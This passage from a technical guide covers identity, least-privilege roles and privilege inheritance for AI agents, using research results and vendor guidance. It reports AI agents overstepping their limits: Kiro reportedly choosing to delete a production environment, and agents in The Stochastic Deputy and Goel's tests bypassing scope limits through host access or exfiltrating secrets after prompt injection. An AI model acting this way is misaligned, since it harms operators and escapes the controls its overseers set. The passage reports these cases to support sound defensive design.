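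NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how organizations should identify agents, delegate authority to them and trace their actions back to a human. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE provides a summary of the comments and still invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whose title uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of the paper's "AI". It eventually aims to produce a practical guide. Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and Booth (2026) continued a NIST series on agent identity in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

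An organization setting up agents today can rely on token exchange itself, but it should check how each product represents the agent in a token, because the drafts still differ on this.

### From creation to deletion

Microsoft recommends that every agent identity have a named owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. The owner approves changes and responds to incidents. If the owner leaves the company, administrators can suspend the agent until it has a new owner. Reviewers can compare the agent's roles with the written statement to identify excessive permissions, which a list of permissions alone doesn't reveal.

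The agent then needs credentials. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys, which are usually long-lived and hard to replace, and work for anyone who obtains them. They recommend short-lived credentials that the system renews automatically. At each renewal, the system can also check the agent's software and surroundings, and refuse a new credential if something has changed. The language model must never have access to credentials, since injected text could cause it to disclose them.

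A credential's lifetime limits how long an agent can keep making calls after an administrator suspends it. Many services validate a token from its signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so they accept it until it expires. The examples in RFC 8693 include one token that lasts 60 seconds and one that lasts an hour. An agent making two calls a second could make up to 120 more calls with the first and 7,200 with the second.

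Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, according to Jones and colleagues. If Leo logs out, or an administrator revokes his original token, the agent's token for the shipping service may continue to work unless the deployment is set up to cancel it too.

A service can cut off access faster by asking the authorization server whether each token is still active, a process called introspection, though this adds an extra request every time. Introspection follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to be wary of remembered authorization decisions. Services can also subscribe to the OpenID Foundation's signals and discard tokens when they receive a warning. A reasonable compromise is to accept short-lived tokens for routine reads and use introspection for refunds and deletions.

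Suspension stops an agent while people investigate, and it should preserve the account's roles and history. It also has to cancel refresh tokens, which a program can use to get new access tokens without the user. Deletion is for agents that nobody needs any longer, and it should remove their role assignments in every connected system. Booth and colleagues suggest using the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) standard to create, update and revoke agent identities across systems. Administrators should not reuse a deleted agent's identifier, because old log entries would then appear to describe the new agent.

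Microsoft advises teams to practice disabling an agent before they need to. AWS says annual access reviews, which companies often carry over from human accounts, are too infrequent for agents whose tools and prompts change much faster.

### One stable identity or a new one for each task

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Giving the agent a new identity for each task makes a stolen credential useless once the task ends, keeps log entries from different tasks separate, and prevents permissions from carrying over to the next task.

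Giving an agent a new identity for each ticket makes administration harder. An agent that handles 2,000 tickets a day would need 2,000 identities a day, each with role assignments that the system has to create and remove. A reviewer could not easily see what the agent had done over a month, and suspending it would mean finding every identity it currently held. Separation of duties would also fail, as it does whenever one individual has several identifiers.

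Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent, which stays the same for the life of that identity. Microsoft also favors a stable identity and puts time limits on roles, tokens and approvals instead. A stable identity seems the better default, because short-lived tokens provide most of the isolation that separate identities would. Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which carry a unique identifier and details such as a payment amount, so nobody can reuse them for a different transaction or a larger amount.

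This leaves open what counts as one agent. Two copies of the support agent that do the same job for the same owner can share an identity if the log records which copy acted. A version that also handles supplier invoices has a different purpose and needs different roles, so it should have its own identity even if it runs the same model.

### Log fields that attribute an action

AWS wants audit trails to attribute every action unambiguously to an agent or a human. Kasselman and colleagues set out the minimum that an audit record must contain, and Microsoft's list adds the role and the effective scope. Combined, they would give an entry like this one for Leo's question:

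| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | `support-agent` |
| User on whose behalf it acted | `leo@shop.example` |
| Role and effective scope | order-viewer, limited to reading shipments |
| Tool and resource | `get_shipment`, parcel 1182 |
| Action and decision | read, allowed |
| Time and correlation ID | December 4, 2026, 14:07:31 UTC; task 58213 |
| Risk state behind the decision | no warnings |
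| Revocation or other remedy, with its cause | none |

The correlation ID is a number that every system attaches to its records of the same task. An investigator can use it to follow Leo's request from the host through the tool to the shipping service. The log should also include refused requests, since a series of refusals may be the earliest sign that someone is misleading the agent. Kasselman and colleagues require records that reveal tampering. They also advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, so that someone reading the log can't steal the token.

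The enforcement point or target service should write these entries. Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's responses is "useless for forensics" because it omits the tool calls and authorization decisions. The responses may also be wrong, for example by mentioning one parcel lookup when the model made ten.

Even a complete entry shows only whose authority the agent used, not whether Leo wanted the action. If the agent followed malicious instructions in a delivery note, the entry for the resulting tool call would still name Leo and `support-agent`, with a valid role and scope. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where information came from. To determine whether Leo or the delivery note prompted the call, an investigator also needs the messages and tool results that the model received beforehand, stored under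 the same correlation ID.

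## Designing narrow roles for agents

An agent with its own account can still do far too much if that account holds a broad role. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance describes how this tends to happen. A team gives a new agent a "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which takes write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than the fix requires and rarely goes back to narrow it.

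Microsoft recommends building roles around discrete tasks instead of teams or org charts, with each role matching the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as "Create a draft ticket". A role written for an employee usually covers everything that person might do in a year, so an agent given that role for one task gets the permissions for all of them.

### From a job to roles

The designer starts by listing the agent's tasks and the operations each one needs. Those operations depend on how the agent will do the task. To find parcels that have stopped moving, an agent could compare the times of carrier scans, or it could read customers' complaints. Both methods might work, but reading complaints requires access to private messages. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an optimizer can find exactly the permissions one plan requires and still grant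 too much, because another plan would have needed less. They would have the agent choose its plan with permissions in mind. If $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that reach goal $g$ at an acceptable quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ the permissions that plan $\pi$ needs and $G$ the permissions already granted, the agent looks for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

If no plan fits, the system can ask for a specific extra permission or offer a reduced result. A designer creating a role has no $G$ yet, so they must compare the plans' permission sets directly.

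Sometimes no single set of permissions is the smallest that would let an agent do its task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the OAuth scopes that Google lists for every method of 517 APIs. Where a method has several scopes, any one of them is enough, and the developer chooses. Suppose one scope gives access to the full text of a few files and another gives access only to the titles of all files. Neither scope includes all the access the other gives, so least privilege doesn't determine which to grant, and somebody has to decide which exposure is worse.

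Next, the designer groups the tasks into roles. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes giving each role the data that its group of processes touches, checking that no role reaches data its processes don't need, and regrouping more finely if one does. A stricter check is whether every task in the role needs every permission in it. A role that combines finding faults with fixing them would fail, because finding a fault doesn't require write access. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for acting on it, and extra approval for deleting data, exporting data or changing privileges.

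Finally, each role needs a scope. Microsoft advises limiting it by resource (such as one site or workspace), by data (such as a collection or sensitivity label) and by operation. Export should be listed as a separate operation, since an agent that may read one record at a time doesn't necessarily need to download the whole table. Cloud platforms already have some suitably narrow roles. *Securing Azure AI Agents* (SudhaS, 2026) describes an agent that summarizes documents and has only the "Storage Blob Data Reader" role, which lets it read stored files but not change or delete them.

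### The parcel agent, before and after

Suppose the online shop from earlier sections runs an agent every night to look for stuck parcels. The shop keeps six kinds of record: orders, shipments, stock, customers, tickets and payments. The team first gives the agent a reader role with six permissions, one for each kind of record. When the team also wants the agent to open tickets and rebook lost parcels, it switches the agent to the existing operations-editor role, which can read, create, update and delete all six kinds of record. The agent now has 24 permissions.

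Listing the tasks gives a much shorter set:

| Role | Task | Permissions | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| parcel-finder | find parcels that no carrier has scanned for three days | read shipment, read order | every night |
| ticket-opener | open a ticket for each one, unless it already has one | read ticket, create ticket | every night |
| parcel-rebooker | rebook a lost parcel with another carrier | read shipment, update shipment | after approval |

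The three roles contain five different permissions instead of 24. The host activates the first two roles for the nightly search, which gives the agent four permissions. It opens a separate session with two permissions for a rebooking. Malicious text in a delivery note could still make the agent open misleading tickets, but not delete an order or touch a payment. The original reader role was also too broad, since the search needs only two of its six permissions.

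The number of permissions does not measure their scope, since "read shipment" is one permission whether it covers one warehouse or all ten. The shop could limit parcel-finder to one warehouse, hide customers' names and addresses, and let parcel-rebooker change only the carrier field. These limits would keep the count at five but greatly reduce what a misled agent could do.

### AWS's three layers and the permissions boundary

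AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* names four identities in an agent's work. One is the agent's entry in the company directory. AWS assigns the limits on permissions to the other three:

| Layer | What it identifies | Limits AWS places there | For the parcel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service identity | the cloud role the agent's program runs under | broad limits on capability | at most the five permissions |
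| Transaction | a single call, with temporary credentials | limits on each operation | update parcel 1182 only |
| User | the person the agent acts for, if there is one | limits based on that person's access | for Leo, shipments from Leo's warehouse only |

A request must satisfy every layer that applies, as under the intersection rule in the previous section. The layers change at different paces. Administrators may review the service role every few months, while the host can set new transaction limits for every task.

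The service layer also needs protection against someone later widening the role. AWS offers a permissions boundary, a policy that sets the maximum permissions a role can have but grants none itself. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, the boundary for a user, Shirley, covers three services. An administrator then gives Shirley a policy that allows creating users, but Shirley still can't create one because user management is outside the boundary. If the shop limits the parcel agent's boundary to its five permissions and a colleague attaches the operations-editor policy during an outage, the agent still has five permissions, not 24.

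The boundary works only if neither the agent nor whoever edits its roles can change it. AWS's sample policies therefore prevent a delegated administrator from editing the boundary policies or removing them from an account.

On AWS, a permissions boundary does not always block the actions it omits. A resource can have its own policy naming who may use it, and if that policy grants access directly to a running session of a role in the same account, the grant works even when the boundary omits the action. Agents that assume a role make their requests through such sessions. The boundary should therefore explicitly deny the most dangerous actions, because an explicit denial overrides any grant.

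Narrowing a role can break legitimate work, so it helps to test the new policy first. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a log-only mode for this. The gateway records the live requests that the policy would refuse but still allows them, so the policy provides no protection during the test.

### Temporary elevation

The parcel-rebooker role could use temporary elevation, in which an agent keeps a minimal baseline role and gains a stronger one only for the work that needs it. Suppose a carrier loses parcel 1182. In its nightly session, the agent opens a ticket proposing a new booking. A warehouse manager approves the ticket, and the host starts a new session with only the parcel-rebooker role, a policy limited to that parcel and a credential that lasts 15 minutes. The agent makes the booking and the host closes the session. If the host crashes before closing it,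 the credential still expires.

AWS suggests sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Microsoft warns that "temporary access that lacks an expiry mechanism becomes permanent access in practice", because someone then has to remember to remove it. AWS also warns against responding to an access error by simply adding the missing permission. The role may be too narrow, but injected text may also have led the agent outside its task.

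Restricting the agent to one parcel does more to contain it if it is misled than the 15-minute limit, since an agent can make many calls before a credential expires. Expiry also does not cancel requests the agent has already submitted to another service, and Zhou and Zhang note that revoking the credential does not either. If the booking request times out, the host has to check with the carrier whether it went through before trying again, or the shop may pay for two deliveries.

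### Resource hierarchies in AC4A

Limiting a session to one parcel requires a way to name that parcel in a permission. Sharma and Grossman (2026) propose a general notation in *AC4A*. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, like folders in a file system. A calendar's tree might run from year to month to day. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, so `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with "read" lets the agent see June's events. Permission for a month covers all its days, and a question mark stands for any value.

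When the agent calls a tool, AC4A intercepts the call and uses a function supplied by the application to determine which permissions the call needs. The call goes ahead only if the permissions the user has granted include everything it needs. In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with read permission for June could check that month's availability, but AC4A refused its attempts to read July and to create an event on June 29. The agent could search all flights, but it could book flight DL 1847 only after the user granted permission to book that flight. The same permissions work for an agent that uses a browser, because AC4A covers the forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees them.

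Permissions in this form are finer-grained than a typical role, and a role can contain them. The main drawback is that somebody has to write the mapping from calls to resources and keep it up to date. A request for events from January 1 to February 15 could map to 46 separate days or to two whole months. The monthly mapping is easier to write, but the user then has to grant access to both months. If the mapping is wrong, AC4A enforces the wrong rule. On web pages, AC4A also leaves unmapped elements visible, so a redesigned page could expose data that the old mapping hid.

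AC4A's permissions last until somebody removes them. Sharma and Grossman warn that an agent allowed to change one event could later use that permission to delete another on the same date. AC4A also has no numeric conditions, so a limit such as "checkout under $200" needs its own entry in the tree. Their case studies show that the checks work in a prototype but don't measure how much work users have to do or how often the mappings fail. AC4A doesn't determine which permissions to grant.

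### Learning roles by removing tools

Companies with many employees often design roles through role mining, in which an algorithm takes a table of the permissions each person holds and looks for a small set of roles that reproduces it. A new agent has no row in that table, so the algorithm has no permissions from which to derive its role. Tools that suggest a policy from activity logs, such as AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, work only after the agent has run for a while, presumably with broader permissions than it will end up with.

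Even with a history, frequent use doesn't prove need. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, test need directly by taking tools away. Their system runs an agent in a sandbox that it can reset, hides some of the tools and records whether the agent still completes the task. For a tool $t$, a task $\tau$ and a set $S$ of other available tools, necessity is the difference the tool makes to the chance of success:

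$$N(t \mid \tau, S) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid \tau,\ S \cup \{t\}] - \Pr[\text{success} \mid \tau,\ S]$$

In one test case, an operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the tool that creates issues cut it to 8%. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although 31% of unrestricted runs had used it to search the logs. Without it, the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. A method that selects tools by how often they are used would have kept the command line, one of the most dangerous tools an agent can have.

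Forty-seven tools have about 140 trillion possible subsets, so PRISM cannot try them all. It builds roles in stages:

1. It makes 512 sandbox runs per benchmark, concentrating on cases where the outcome is uncertain, high-risk tools are present and few tools remain. From these runs it trains a model to predict whether a task will succeed with any given set of tools.
2. It groups tasks that can share a set of tools. More roles make each set smaller, and PRISM stops adding them at the point where the benefit levels off.
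3. It trims each role against a simulated attacker who takes over whichever tool gives the widest access. The blast radius is the largest share of all high-risk tools that this attacker can reach, moving from one tool to the next wherever the output of one can feed another.
4. It trains a router that assigns a role to each new task from the task description alone. When the router is unsure between two roles, it grants only the tools they share and asks the user about the rest, which happened in 6.8% of sessions.

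Luo and colleagues tested this on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks (AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu), using four language models and five repetitions. They compared it with full authorization, two role-mining algorithms that used call records (RoleMiner and GNRM), and four agent defenses. The four defenses were ToolEmu's risk identifier, which disables high-risk tools; GuardAgent, which audits actions as they occur; CaMeL, which separates the agent's plan from untrusted data; and Progent, which applies written rules to tool calls.

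| Method | Task success | Roles | Tools per role or session | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full authorization | 79.4% | 1.0 | 45.7 | 100.0% |
| RoleMiner | 64.2% | 18.3 | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| GNRM | 67.8% | 15.6 | 19.0 | 61.7% |
| ToolEmu's risk identifier | 70.9% | – | 17.4 | 44.9% |
| GuardAgent | 75.8% | – | 16.1 | 39.2% |
| CaMeL | 77.1% | – | 15.3 | 36.5% |
| Progent | 76.3% | – | 14.0 | 33.8% |
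| PRISM | 78.2% | 6.7 | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9 and the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%. The same agents succeeded on 78.2% of tasks with PRISM and 79.4% with every tool, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the failures therefore have little to do with missing permissions. The role-mining algorithms had the lowest task success, even with records to learn from, because they dropped essential tools that agents rarely used. They also kept dangerous tools that agents used often.

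Measuring blast radius somewhat favors PRISM, since PRISM is designed to minimize it and the other methods aren't. A test with AgentDojo's 486 prompt injection cases is more convincing. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full authorization, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. But Luo and colleagues wrote the Progent rules themselves, and an experienced administrator might have written tighter ones.

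All of the experiments used single agents in simulated environments, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) date from 2024. A stronger model might manage with fewer tools, or find a harmful use for one that seemed safe. PRISM also assumes that the mix of tasks stays stable. A company could use the basic method without the rest of the system by removing one tool at a time in a test environment and checking whether the agent still does its job.

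### Are roles too static for agents?

Some researchers doubt that roles suit agents at all. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed more than 200 papers and called for a move from static RBAC to authorization that adapts to risk. They worry that an agent's permissions stay the same when its trustworthiness changes, for instance after it reads a malicious web page. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, object that RBAC relies on code behaving as expected for its role. An agent decides what to do as it goes, so it is hard to predict from a role's name how the agent will use the role.

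Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much a fixed role leaves exposed. The test used 600 task descriptions from a fictional company with 15 permissions, weighted by risk, and six departments, each with a fixed role. A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, predicted from each description which permissions the task required. On the other 100 tasks, the department role alone removed an average of 3.55 permissions and reduced the risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%. The role and the model together removed an average of 12.61 permissions and reduced the exposure by 84.4%.

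The classifier also made mistakes, and 23% of tasks in the combined system lost at least one permission they needed. No configuration met the 10% limit that Noyan had set before the experiment. The 84.4% figure includes these wrongly removed permissions, so it overstates the useful reduction.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) suggests combining the two approaches. An administrator approves coarse roles in advance, which set the most an agent may ever do, and each task then narrows the tools available within the role. The role's limit still applies if the per-task narrowing fails. For example, an attacker who can influence a task description can make Noyan's classifier grant too much, but cannot change the department's role. *MetaPermit* (2026) notes that leaving authorization to a language model can also give similar tasks different permissions from one run to the next.

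Broad roles offer little protection once the classifier has failed. In Noyan's test, the department roles left 72.1% of the weighted exposure in place, and the Engineering role kept 26 of the 31 risk points. But those roles follow the org chart, which Microsoft advises against. PRISM's roles are also fixed before the agent starts, and they removed 78.3% of the tools. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the problem in Noyan's test came from the breadth of the roles. The objection that roles are static is strongest for general-purpose assistants, whose owners can't list the tasks in advance. For an agent with a known job, task-based roles with per-task limits inside them are a sound default.

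### Keeping the number of roles manageable

Narrow roles can multiply until nobody can review them. If the shop had 12 agent tasks, ten warehouses and three levels of data sensitivity, it would need 360 roles to cover every combination. If it checked the warehouse and sensitivity level as attributes instead, it would need only 12 roles, one for each task.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) divides permissions between a fixed table of which roles may use which tools and a run-time filter that limits the records to the agent's part of the organization. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a network operations role that inherits a standard reader role, adds one operation and accepts only data center names that begin with dc1, dc2 or dc3. This one role with a parameter replaces three separate roles, but the reviewer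 has to read the parameter as well as the role's name, and an overly loose pattern could let the agent reach a data center that nobody meant to include.

Adding roles doesn't necessarily make them narrower. When Luo and colleagues replaced PRISM's grouping method with ordinary clustering of tasks, the number of roles rose from 6.7 to 13.1, but the blast radius also grew, from 15.9% to 22.8%. A new role is worthwhile if it keeps a dangerous permission away from tasks that don't need it. Two roles that the host always activates together, under the same approval, could be merged.

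### Reasonable roles that combine badly

Reviewing roles one at a time can miss harm that is only possible when two roles are combined. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole.

Microsoft recommends tools that analyze an agent's combined permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the analysis to permissions spread across several agents, so designers can find combinations that need an approval step or a redesign.

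Banning dangerous pairs of permissions is simple, but it can block legitimate work, as Noyan's experiment showed. One rule removed permission to make web requests from any role that could also read the database, except in the department whose work required both. When Noyan applied three such rules to the department roles without the classifier, they reduced the weighted exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the banned pair. They were blocked because the department's role contained both, so the rule removed one regardless of the task.

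Noyan instead proposed enforcing the ban during the task, when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but did not test this. Another option is dynamic separation of duties, which keeps conflicting roles out of the same session. Task-based roles should make this option less disruptive, because each session would contain fewer unused permissions.

Separate sessions don't help if data can travel between them. The parcel agent could copy an address into a ticket one night, and a later session with permission to write to carriers could read the ticket and send the address out. *ChainCaps* (2026) attaches limits to the data itself. Each value carries a list of the places it may go, and when a tool combines several values, the result may go only where all of them could. On 82 tasks with five models, this cut the attack success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, while the agents still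 completed 96–100% of legitimate tasks. The method works only where the tracking program can detect the data's movements and has accurate descriptions of the tools.

Agents can also exceed a quantity limit together even when each stays within its own. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two others and lets each buy one, so the user ends up with two items. Narrowing either agent's role would not prevent this. The agents need a shared record of the remaining allowance, and each has to check it and reserve a share in a single step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item.

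## How agents inherit privileges they were never assigned

Narrow roles limit an agent only if it has no other source of permissions. The parcel agent's three roles contain five permissions, but the shop might run it on a server where an old script left the database administrator's password in a file. If the agent has a command-line tool, it could read the password and use it to delete every order, although no administrator gave it that permission. This is privilege inheritance, in which an agent gains permissions from a user, host, template or parent agent without being separately assigned them.

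A role review reads the two relations that administrators edit, $UA$ and $PA$. What the agent can actually do is a larger set:

$$P_{\text{actual}} = P_{\text{roles}} \cup P_{\text{host}} \cup P_{\text{session}} \cup P_{\text{connector}} \cup P_{\text{parent}}$$

Only $P_{\text{roles}}$ comes from those two relations. The other four sets come from the machine the agent runs on, the login of the person using it, a connection that many people share, and the agent that started it. (Some platforms also pass permissions down from a template, which the next section covers.)

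### The host process

A program normally runs with the rights of the account that started it and passes those rights to any program it starts. A shell command from an agent can therefore read the same files, use the same network and see the same environment variables (settings that often include keys) as the agent's host program. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) calls this ambient authority. *MalTool* (2026) notes that agents commonly keep credentials in an ordinary file on the device, and that a tool an agent runs inherits access to that file and to the agent's memory.

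Goel, who works at Microsoft, describes a coding agent that needs a command line to run tests. Its container also has API keys, access to internal services and a shared file system, none of which the tests require. Malicious text in a code repository could lead the agent to run a command that sends the keys to an outsider. Every component does what its configuration allows, so the attack involves no software flaw.

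A sandbox doesn't always prevent an agent from inheriting privileges. In another of Goel's scenarios, the agent is confined to a container but can start workflows in a CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests and deploys a company's code. The workflows run outside the container, with production credentials and permission to deploy. A reviewer would find one modest permission in the agent's role, "start workflow", and would have to read the workflows to learn that the agent can change the live product.

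Role assignments don't record which machine an agent runs on or what else that machine stores, so the remedy is to limit what the agent can reach from that machine. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the company's coding agent runs by default with network access off and in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, typically limited to the current project folder. OpenAI allows its own staff to run Codex only in read-only mode or with writing limited to the workspace, and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

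A sandbox doesn't protect keys inside it, so an agent that must call outside services needs a safer way to use them. One option is a credential broker, a separate program that holds the keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a broker that never exposes the underlying OAuth tokens to agents. This keeps an agent from leaking the tokens, but the agent can still do anything the broker allows, so the broker has to check the agent's role on each request.

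### Measuring ambient authority

Goel also tested how often an agent misuses the privileges it inherits. The agent ran on GPT-5.1 and had tools to read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and run a pipeline. Goel ran each of four situations ten times without a defense and ten times with one, 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool it didn't need, reading a secret or sending data out.

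| Situation | Defense | Unsafe runs | Task success | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shell is available, but the task needs only file tools | Tool allowlist | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% | +36 s |
| Repository files contain injected instructions | Content filter | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% | +3,219 s |
| Environment variables contain secrets | Removing the secrets | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | +23 s |
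| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check on the script | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −208 s |

The three defenses that took something away from the agent or refused an action eliminated unsafe runs. The content filter, which was meant to remove bad instructions before they reached the model, left half the runs unsafe and took by far the most time.

The zeros are unsurprising, since an agent can't read a secret that has been removed. The more useful finding is that removing the secrets added only 23 seconds and didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. However, these were synthetic tasks that the agent could finish without the secrets. An agent that had to call a paid service would have failed without a broker or some other source of credentials.

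Each condition also had only ten runs, and zero unsafe runs in ten is compatible with a true unsafe rate as high as 26%. This matters for the policy check because a differently written script might pass it. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration and warns against treating the rates as estimates for real deployments.

### The user's live session

An agent that works in a person's signed-in browser or terminal can do whatever that person can do. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with the person's roles, because the permissions suit an experienced employee who would stop before doing something drastic.

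The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* describes such a case at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use to examine their costs. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally required.

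Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation. In a published reply, it blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Amazon, the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

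The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon initially told the paper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

In both accounts of the December event, the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer using an ordinary tool would have had to choose deletion, and the newspaper's sources say Kiro made that choice. Amazon's published reply doesn't address that point, and its postmortem is internal, so outsiders can't check what Kiro proposed or what the engineer approved. Fortune (2026) later reported that internal documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents"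 before someone deleted the reference. That report is evidence about a wider pattern, but it doesn't settle what happened in December.

Whichever account is correct, giving Kiro a separate role without permission to delete production environments would have prevented the deletion. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which controls access rather than changing the model.

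*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) proposes banning borrowed sessions. Agents would get their own email accounts and their own payment wallets with hard spending limits, and would never use a person's primary account. When an agent has to act for a user, an on-behalf-of token can give it part of the user's authority. Neither measure works if the agent also runs on the user's laptop with access to the browser's saved logins, because it can still reach the session that the new account was supposed to replace.

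### The shared connector

A company often connects an agent to a service with a single company credential and lets every employee use the connection. In Goel's third scenario, developers who can't open a certain code repository can get its contents by asking the company's agent to fetch them. An attacker who takes over one developer's account gets the same access.

A role review would show developers with narrow roles and a connector account with broad read access, which it needs because it serves everyone. Both entries look reasonable, but neither records that the developers can reach the connector through the agent.

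Checking each request against an agent's credential doesn't confine the agent to its task if the credential covers more than the task needs. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this on a hotel data service in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The credential covered three hotels, but the agent was working on only one. In one version, the agent named a hotel in its tool call and the server checked that the credential covered it. When a user gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures, agents requested them in 26 of 41 trials. The server supplied them all 26 times, as designed, because the credential covered all three hotels.

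Baig and colleagues then removed the hotel argument, so that the tool could return data only for the hotel in the current session. In 56 trials with the same kind of request, the tool never returned another hotel's data, but in 12 of them the agent got the data by using other access it had on the host. The test setup had left unprotected the record of the session's scope, which the production design protects with a signed token.

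The paper tested the suspicion that command-line access was to blame by running one Claude model 15 times with a shell and 15 times without. The model never bypassed the limit in either condition. A shell makes a bypass possible, but the models differed widely in whether they attempted one, and a Gemini model did so in 11 of 13 trials. Developers can control an agent's access on the host, but they can't count on a model to show the same restraint after its next update.

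Some agents in the experiment also used a neighboring trial's session, and the log attributed their actions to that trial. Inherited credentials can therefore mislead investigators as well as give an agent more access.

The most direct remedy is to replace the company credential with an on-behalf-of token for each user. If the service can't issue such tokens, a separate connector account for each team at least limits what any one account can access.

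### The parent agent

Many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents. A sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes and have no account of its own, so a reviewer will find no entry for it in $UA$.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent gets nearly all the tools of the main conversation unless its definition lists fewer, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. It may also inherit the main conversation's approval setting. If the user has set the main conversation to skip permission prompts, every sub-agent skips them too, and the developer can't override this for an individual sub-agent. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that this gives sub-agents "full, autonomous system access without any approval prompts". Rules that explicitly deny a tool still apply in this mode, so they are safer for limits that must always hold.

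OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that Codex sub-agents also inherit the sandbox policy, and that Codex reapplies any choices the user made during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file sets different defaults. A developer who marks a sub-agent as read-only should check that it stays read-only after a user loosens the session's permissions.

These defaults make a child as powerful as its parent, but some settings can make it more powerful. A Claude Code sub-agent can connect to an MCP server that the main conversation doesn't have. One good reason to do this is to keep long tool descriptions out of the main conversation, but it also lets the parent use those tools indirectly by delegating to the child. A developer can also set the child to accept file edits automatically, even if the parent has to ask first. Anthropic blocks the most dangerous case by letting a child skip all prompts only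 if its parent does.

### The subset rule

Attenuation means that authority can stay the same or shrink when one agent delegates to another, but never grow. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the rule for a parent delegation $d_p$ and a child delegation $d_c$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Perm}(d_c) &\subseteq \mathrm{Perm}(d_p) & \mathrm{Scope}(d_c) &\subseteq \mathrm{Scope}(d_p)\\
B(d_c) &\leq B_{\text{remaining}}(d_p) & t_{\text{end}}(d_c) &\leq t_{\text{end}}(d_p)
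\end{aligned}
$$

The child's permissions and scope must be a subset of the parent's, its budget $B$ must be no larger than what the parent has left, and its expiry time must be no later than the parent's. If the parent has several children at once, their combined budgets must also fit within what remains.

Suppose the shop splits the nightly parcel search among three agents. A coordinator delegates the search of one warehouse to a finder, which delegates reading carrier scans to a scan reader.

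| Agent | Permissions | Scope | Record limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
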